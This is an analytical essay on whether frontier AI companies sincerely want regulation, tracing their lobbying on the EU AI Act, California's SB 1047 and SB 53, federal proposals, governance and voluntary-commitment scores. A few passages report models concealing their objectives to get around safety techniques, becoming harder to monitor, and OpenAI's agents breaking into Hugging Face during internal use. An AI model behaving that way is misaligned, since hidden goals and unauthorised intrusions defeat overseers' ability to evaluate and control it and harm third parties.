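Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. When they described what capture might look like, most worried about weak regulation or none at all, whereas the public debate was mostly about excessive rules that would protect the largest companies.

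Only three of the interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition. One expert doubted that AI developers were trying to build regulatory barriers, because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason is out of date, since Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to thezvi.

One expert thought that some companies support regulation because they sincerely put public safety first. Another suggested that large companies support it when a competitor is doing something unpopular. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Voluntary commitments can set the agenda, since lawmakers can use the first detailed safety policy a company publishes as a starting point for legislation.

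A newer study also found more pressure against rules than for them. It examined 100 news stories published around four AI events from 2023 to 2025, including negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and found 249 cases that fit patterns of capture. The main arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News stories show only the influence that journalists notice, so the study probably missed much of what companies say in private.

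*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, the companies know more than their regulators, and a few of them have most of the resources. These conditions would make it easier for a company to weaken a rule or turn it against a rival. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company can therefore both ask for regulation and capture it, by supporting the general idea and then removing the parts that would bind it.

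### A level field

In the race model, a legal minimum for safety helped the leader by restraining its closest follower. If Anthropic wants a law for this reason, it should be willing to do much more for safety under a law than on its own. Anthropic told investors roughly this in its share-sale filing. On thezvi's reading, it will admit embedded evaluators on its own but thinks any slowdown has to be industry-wide. A month later, it delayed its next training run on its own, so it was willing to do somewhat more than it had told investors.

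A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues a less flattering explanation. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend little more while their competitors have to catch up. This fits some of Amodei's proposals, since Anthropic already assesses the risks of internal use and works with embedded evaluators, but not the waiting period, which would be more than four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic plans to try on its own.

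### Are mild rules meant to prevent harsher ones?

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) why a company might restrain itself before any law requires it. Citizens who want a strict law have to spend time and money campaigning for it. If the industry voluntarily gives them part of what they want, the rest may no longer be worth campaigning for.

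Suppose a strict law is worth $50 million to the public and a campaign for it costs $30 million. The public campaigns because it would gain $20 million. If the industry first adopts measures worth $25 million to the public, the law would add only another $25 million, less than the cost of the campaign. The public then doesn't campaign, and it is $5 million better off than if it had fought for the law. Maxwell and his colleagues found evidence for their theory in the United States, where companies reduced toxic emissions more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups.

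A company's restraint may be good for the public even if its motive is selfish, but only if the restraint lasts. Once campaigners stop pressing for it, a company can weaken a voluntary measure more easily than a law.

The timing of Amodei's second essay fits the theory. He published it after voters had shown in the midterm elections that they were unhappy about AI, and weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already had a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently (Common Dreams), and any AI company would prefer a wait of 60 to 90 days to that ban.

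Other evidence counts against the idea that AI companies ask for regulation to prevent harsher rules. Amodei asked for compulsory tests in 2023, when Congress showed no sign of passing anything stricter, and again in June 2026, when Republicans controlled Congress and the president opposed strict rules. He also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, whereas a company trying to prevent harsher rules would ask for a law that stops states from going further.

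### Does the company want protection from lawsuits?

In September, Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Townhall added that Amodei's first essay did not mention product liability. Audits cost a large company little, but damages grow with the harm its products do, so Anthropic would benefit greatly from accepting audits in place of liability.

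Amodei rejected that trade in his second essay. He wrote that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", as thezvi quotes him. This is the clearest case of a company's request contradicting one of the proposed motives. Anthropic might still benefit a little, because a company that has passed an official test can more easily persuade a court that it was careful.

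Sacks thinks liability already gives the companies a selfish reason to slow down, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to enormous claims. But liability is a weaker incentive when a company can't pay the claims in full. Anthropic told investors that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover its exposure.

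### Who is the company trying to impress?

Amodei openly uses Anthropic's reputation with recruits to influence other companies. thezvi accepts that this works but worries that candidates, who have to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, may praise safety practices that did not really affect their choice. Rivals would then copy the practices that sound good in job interviews.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares less. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its share-sale filing on 1 June, and by 10 June Amodei was asking the government for mandatory tests of the company's future products. That timing would be odd if he only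 wanted to impress investors.

Reputation is the hardest of these motives to test, because the best evidence against it would be a sacrifice that nobody heard about. The closest example is Anthropic's delay of Mythos. Amodei did not reveal the delay's full length until October, but the restriction itself was public and got a lot of attention.

### Who inside a company can choose caution?

A chief executive's sincerity matters less if investors or staff can overrule it. OpenAI's founders tried to deal with this by putting the company under a nonprofit board that had no duty to maximize profit. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

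The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its employees or the backing of Microsoft, its largest investor. They did not cite a particular model's safety as their reason, so the crisis did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous release. But it suggests that a board would need the support of its staff, and staff who own shares may lose money if the board chooses caution.

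In the same month, Amodei rejected a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). The proposal might have tempted someone who only wanted to win the race, though merging with a company in turmoil was also a bad business risk.

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a for-profit public benefit corporation and owns about a quarter of it. OpenAI had capped what investors could earn, but the new structure gave them ordinary shares without a cap. The foundation therefore kept formal control, while investors had more to gain from fast growth.

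Anthropic divides control between its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its seven founders. The Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but it could appoint directors who would (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). On most other shareholder matters, a single special share carries 50.1% of the votes. The founders decide by majority how to use it, so four of them can outvote all public shareholders combined (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*).

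This protects Amodei from shareholders who want faster releases and from those who want slower ones. The trust is the main check on the founders, but thezvi finds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also considers it a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former official in Trump's White House. Anthropic also used an exemption from the stock exchange's usual independence rules to put its president, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

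The founders also have their own money at stake. Each holds more than 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $26 billion at the closing price on 30 November. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which would leave each with about $5 billion. The pledge weakens the financial motive to hurry, but a founder who cares about a charity may still want the shares to rise.

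### What did Anthropic tell its investors?

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public. In it, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said this concern existed even within its own organization. It also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure whether they were aligned.

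Anthropic also told investors that pursuing its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurt shareholders in the near term. Anyone who bought the shares had therefore accepted that Anthropic might hold back a profitable model for safety reasons, and would find it harder to complain later.

These warnings are weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem. Companies list every serious risk in such filings partly because investors can sue over an omitted one. CBS News quotes an expert on share sales who said that long lists are common. But a company trying to raise its share price would not invent these risks. The filing is mainly evidence against the theory that Anthropic talks about extinction only to politicians and recruits.

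Anthropic's emphasis changed with its audience. thezvi thought that the company's filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. According to him, the core of its business plan is to have AI improve itself, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A month later, Amodei asked Congress to limit the speed of the same process. The level-field explanation accounts for this, since a company can plan to compete and still want a law that slows everyone down. But an investor who had read only the filing would not have expected such a strong request.

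Anthropic's contracts may limit its caution more than its shareholders do. It owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year if spread evenly, and can't cancel most of it. At the end of June it had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for two to three years of these payments without any revenue. It can easily afford to delay a model for a few months, but a delay of several years would be much harder because it would be paying for computers rented to build and run the models it was holding back.

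## What did the companies do when laws were drafted?

Many of the letters that companies send to lawmakers become public, so outsiders can check whether a company that asked for regulation still supported it once there was a draft law, even though they can only guess at the company's motives.

### OpenAI and the European AI Act

In May and June 2023, Altman toured world capitals calling for global regulation of AI. The European Union was already writing the most comprehensive AI law in the world, and OpenAI had asked officials to narrow it. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes documents about this request, which Time magazine obtained through freedom of information requests.

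In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the EU's draft AI law. The draft placed strict requirements, such as traceability and human oversight, on AI classed as "high risk". OpenAI wanted its general-purpose models kept out of that class. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", the company wrote, though it accepted that people could put the model to high-risk uses. IBM made much the same argument to the Senate in May 2023, while OpenAI's Sam Altman argued for licensing the models themselves.

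| What OpenAI asked for in 2022 | What the European Parliament approved in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models should not count as high-risk by default | No such default, but a separate category of "foundation models" with fewer duties, including risk assessments |
| Drop an amendment that made AI high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work | The amendment is gone |
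| Exempt minor uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions | An exemption for systems that merely help people make decisions |

OpenAI got most of what it wanted, but Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to loosen the law's demands on large developers, so the effect of OpenAI's paper alone is unclear. OpenAI also wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first. This change might even have improved safety.

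The paper also predates OpenAI's public calls for regulation, so it doesn't prove that the company was asking for rules while resisting them. Altman's remarks are better evidence. In May 2023, the month he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the law. He soon withdrew the threat.

The Parliament still had to agree on a final text with the member states. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Like American companies, the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter regulation.

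The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it. Developers of the most powerful models also have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. OpenAI had won its argument about the high-risk label, but it still had to accept these extra duties for its largest models.

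In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code that explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious American attempt to make safety a legal condition for releasing an AI model. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. The bill was milder than Altman's 2023 proposal because it did not require developers to get a licence.

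OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to state senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. The argument for federal rules has some merit, because a company sells the same model in every state. But Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so without SB 1047 there would be no law of this kind.

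Google and Meta also wrote against the bill. Meta mainly objected that developers would be less willing to publish their models' weights if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company, xAI. In September more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill.

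Anthropic's position changed as Wiener amended the bill. In July 2024 it offered support only if he made changes. It wanted him to drop a proposed state agency and to have the state punish companies mainly after their models had caused harm, instead of enforcing detailed standards beforehand. Wiener made many of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to Gavin Newsom, the governor, that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

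This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's July 2023 testimony, in which he wanted the government to keep any model that failed its tests off the market. He explained Anthropic's caution in a June 2026 essay. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. That explanation is reasonable, but the same uncertainty existed when he asked the Senate for compulsory tests.

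Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings, and that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to most of the thresholds the companies have proposed.

### The turn against regulation in 2025

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and wanted to remove limits on AI. By March, the leading companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to describing the policies they needed to grow and beat China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025).

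That month the companies sent the White House their suggestions for a national AI plan, and none of them asked for a licence or a requirement that models pass a check before release. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, combined with federal preemption, which means national rules override state laws. Google also asked for preemption. Anthropic asked the government to develop its own ability to test models for national security risks and to tighten controls on chip exports.

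In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He had proposed nearly the same requirement in his Senate testimony two years earlier. OpenAI's models had become much more capable since then, so his support for licensing should have grown if it had depended on the danger.

House Republicans then passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. Amodei opposed it publicly, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous".

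Meanwhile Wiener had written a milder bill, SB 53. It required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but did not forbid them to release anything. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, while the legislature was still considering it. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI did not endorse the bill before Newsom signed it on 29 September. A year later, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) listed SB 53 among the laws the company "has supported".

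New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the text close to SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they supported the law.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign laws up to June 2026, finds the same pattern across the United States. The strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Anthropic was content with modest rules at the time, and on the page where it published its compliance framework for SB 53, it asked for "flexible, lightweight requirements" at the national level, limited to the largest developers.

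### Money for elections

In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections), with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The group wanted a single, light national standard for AI regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political committees.

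In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to the opposing side through Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This was at most a fifth of what Leading the Future had started with. Anthropic gave company money, while OpenAI could say that Brockman's gift was a private matter, but legislators deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill had little reason to care about the difference.

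Brockman's position has since become harder to describe. In November 2026 he and Altman jointly called for limits on superintelligence.

Despite the spending, AI was still an issue in the November 2026 midterms. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

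### The voluntary review of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but it lets officials examine a covered model for up to 30 days before its developer shares it with other trusted partners.

A rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days for the review, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. No company has to accept the review. The order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to the law firm post Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

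OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law in the same week, which Khan (2026) examined provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the plan, CAISI would test every frontier model but could not stop a release. OpenAI had again accepted compulsory tests, but not a power to refuse permission, which Altman had wanted in 2023.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law two days after Trump's order. The draft included audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the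 draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### How strict was Anthropic's June proposal?

On 10 June Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, as Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported. In an essay published the same day, Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release.

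Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a separate framework. The framework would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would therefore cover a laboratory that spends heavily on research but has no product yet, but not a large bank that only adapts small models.

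Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted version, try the developer's most capable models, and say in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

The framework is less strict about releases than the essay. It lists the power to block models under "possible approaches", not among its recommendations, and suggests that lawmakers could begin with a weaker power. The agency could act only on certain violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or a finding that the developer's models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the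 problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. In one version, the agency would have to ask a court first.

Under Anthropic's framework, a developer has to engage an evaluator regularly but doesn't need a review before each launch, so a dangerous model could be on sale for months before anyone outside the company assessed it. Regulators, by contrast, must approve an aircraft design before airlines may carry passengers in it. The agency's powers look more like a recall, with a ban on the next model, than like approval before release. The ban could still deter a careless company because it would be very expensive.

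According to Axios, the proposal went "far beyond anything currently under serious consideration in Washington". So Anthropic took little immediate risk by making it.

### Preemption in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It originally barred states from placing additional requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead set a federal minimum and allow stricter state laws.

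The U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that uses a model only internally has not deployed it. Any duty that begins with deployment would not cover internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Companies can also oppose a law through a trade association without putting their own names to it. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

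Musk had backed SB 1047, but his company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law. The Justice Department also sued, and Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Even a mild law could fail without AI companies having to fight it. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed a transparency law for frontier AI developers, and a state House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

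### OpenAI's reversal in September

On 9 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory incident reports, with duties that depend on what a model can do. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described this as a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation.

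Lehane also endorsed four California bills. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and NDTV reported that the company had lobbied against some. The legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI's support could influence only the governor, who signed two of them that day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

Most of these bills require little of OpenAI. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent assessors but does not oblige developers to hire them. AB 1405 regulates auditors, and Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that they would not have to register until 2029. AB 1864 makes companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Only SB 1119, which requires risk assessments and audits of companion chatbots that children use,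 would put substantial new duties on companies like OpenAI.

OpenAI asked for one rule that would have embarrassed it, a requirement that developers notify any organization whose security their models breached during testing. It also asked Congress not to let safety rules become rules against open models. The second request counts somewhat against the suspicion that OpenAI wants regulation in order to suppress free competitors.

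### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei and OpenAI both made new proposals on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. Amodei named five principles for legislation. OpenAI proposed "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and a requirement that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
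| Risk assessment | Before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally | Proof of sufficient safeguards before each threshold |
| Testing | Independent tests and audits | Evaluations, with no tester named |
| Outsiders inside the company | Embedded evaluators | Not mentioned |
| AI that improves AI | A wait of 60 to 90 days | No specific rule |
| Overall pace | Safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further | Limits on AI's intelligence relative to people, with no figures |
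| Who enforces it | The government, which could block training or release | Nobody named |

Amodei's waiting period is the most concrete of these ideas. According to Ekonomist's Turkish report *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, it would apply to frontier models with substantially higher capabilities, and an agency could extend it considerably. The wait could matter a lot because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

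If a company finishes a new model every 120 days, a 60-day wait would leave 60 days to use each model for research before its successor arrived. A 90-day wait would leave only 30 days, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait leaves 106. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so their work would slow but not stop.

A company might try to avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement across several models, none "substantially" more capable than the one before. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through the full wait.

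OpenAI would base its thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model. This is a sensible place to start, because OpenAI says more capable models have become harder to monitor. But a perplexity score depends on the test text, so rivals would have to agree on one text and keep it out of their training data. OpenAI also leaves open where the first threshold lies and who would decide whether a company had passed it, and no company can break the rule until somebody settles those questions.

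Common Dreams judged Amodei's plan more detailed and explicit than those of the other large companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was "no path forward without regulation". Neither remark commits a company to a particular bill. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen pointed out that similar appeals in September had not yet led to any new laws.

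### Which duties before release are now in force?

No American law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to get permission before it releases a general-purpose model. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A large developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment, by the day it releases the model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models.

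The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes. The law therefore relies mostly on publicity, and companies control much of what they publish. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 but uses another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, to make its actual decisions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar transparency law, SB 315, which Anthropic and OpenAI supported.

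The European duties are stronger. Since August 2025, the developer of a model with systemic risk has had to test it and reduce its risks. Companies that signed the European code also promised to give regulators a report on each such model by the time they put it on the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission does not approve models in advance, so the developer still decides when its assessment is good enough for a release.

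### Did support grow with the risk?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that growing risk changed their positions. OpenAI attributed its September endorsements to a recent jump in capabilities, and Amodei gave Claude Mythos as his main reason for supporting more than transparency requirements. The timing in 2026 fits this explanation. But growing risk can't explain why Altman proposed licences in 2023 and then called government approval disastrous in 2025, a reversal that the change of president explains better.

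Another possible explanation is that companies are more willing to support laws that are far from passing. OpenAI asked for a licensing agency when nobody was about to create one, but opposed SB 1047 when it was close to becoming law. Anthropic also made its strictest proposals when Congress was not considering anything similar. However, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while the legislature could still have rejected it, so how close a law was to passing does not fully explain the companies' positions either.

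The record on actual bills best fits the explanation that the companies support laws when they are mild. The frontier safety laws that both companies now support all let the developer decide whether to release a model. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which could have stopped a release, and Anthropic gave it qualified support after asking for weaker enforcement. The evidence is thin, because SB 1047 is the only such American bill on which all four took a clear position. If the new Congress wrote Amodei's waiting period into a bill, that would be a better test, because Anthropic would have to decide whether to support a strict law that might pass.

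| Company | Bill or law | Position | Could the law stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act, early drafts (2022) | Wanted general-purpose models out of the high-risk class | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| OpenAI | SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Yes |
| OpenAI | SB 53 (2025) | Asked for other ways to comply, claimed support later | No |
| OpenAI | SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Endorsed after the legislature passed them | No |
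| Anthropic | SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for amendments, then gave qualified support | Yes |
| Anthropic | Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | No, it would have blocked such laws |
| Anthropic | SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed before it passed | No |
| Google | SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Yes |
| Meta | SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Yes |
| Microsoft | EU AI Act, early drafts | Wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses | Yes, for high-risk systems |
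| xAI | SB 1047 (2024) | Musk supported it | Yes |
| xAI | Colorado's AI Act (2026) | Sued | No |

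## Have the companies kept their safety promises?

The companies still decide for themselves whether to release a model, so a lot depends on what they have promised voluntarily. Some of these promises date from July 2023, long enough ago to check whether the companies have kept them.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

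The first commitment was to "internal and external red-teaming" of new models. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to use independent experts and to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the effects of connecting a model to tools, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias. OpenAI had already done most of this for GPT-4, so the commitment mainly required it to continue what it was doing.

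News reports such as PYMNTS's *White House* described the tests as something the companies would do before release, but the commitment itself is looser. It applies to "all major public releases of new models within scope", sets no minimum for the length of the tests or the number of outside testers, and doesn't make release depend on the results. A company could find a serious danger, describe it in a report, release the model the next day and still have kept the commitment as written.

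The promises were also narrow in scope. The first seven companies limited them to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could release a model slightly weaker than the leader's without having to test it. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. OpenAI later released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and under either version it could argue that it did not have to publish a report because stronger models already existed.

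*White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, pointed out on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not cancel the commitments.

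### How 16 companies scored

The most thorough check so far is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. As evidence, they accepted only what each of the 16 companies had itself published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, journalism or outside analysis. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company on its flagship model. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. The two agreed on 363 and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

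OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Anthropic got 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3%, according to the results section of the published paper. (The same paper's abstract gives 54%, the journal's web page 52%, and a preprint 53%.)

| Commitment | What Wang and colleagues found |
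|---|---|
| Test models with internal and external red teams | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered every risk on the list |
| Share information about risks | All 16 had joined a forum for this, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34.4%, with eight companies at zero |
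| Help users recognize AI-made audio and images | Average of 92.2% |
| Publish reports on new models | Every company reported what its model could do |
| Research risks to society | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | No company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |

The paper gives two average scores for the protection of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower one must be right, because only five companies scored anything. Three of them got two of the three points, and the other two can't have got more than one each. That makes eight points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

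The six highest scorers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership helped some of them earn a point for sharing information about risks, but one point out of 30 explains little of the gap. The commitments also suit some companies better than others. Wang and colleagues doubt that the commitment to protect model weights made sense for companies that mostly don't develop models.

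### Disclosure and conduct

A company earns a point in this study by publishing evidence of a practice. If it protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about how, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, it gets no point. Describing its red teaming earns the point whether the testers had six months or a week. OpenAI earned the top score for a period that included the launch of GPT-4o. Unnamed employees said the company had squeezed the final safety tests for that model into one week.

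Some of the points are also weak evidence that a company kept its promises. Half the companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they satisfied the commitment on labelling such content without doing anything. Without that commitment, the average score falls from 53% to about 47%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had never defined what would be enough.

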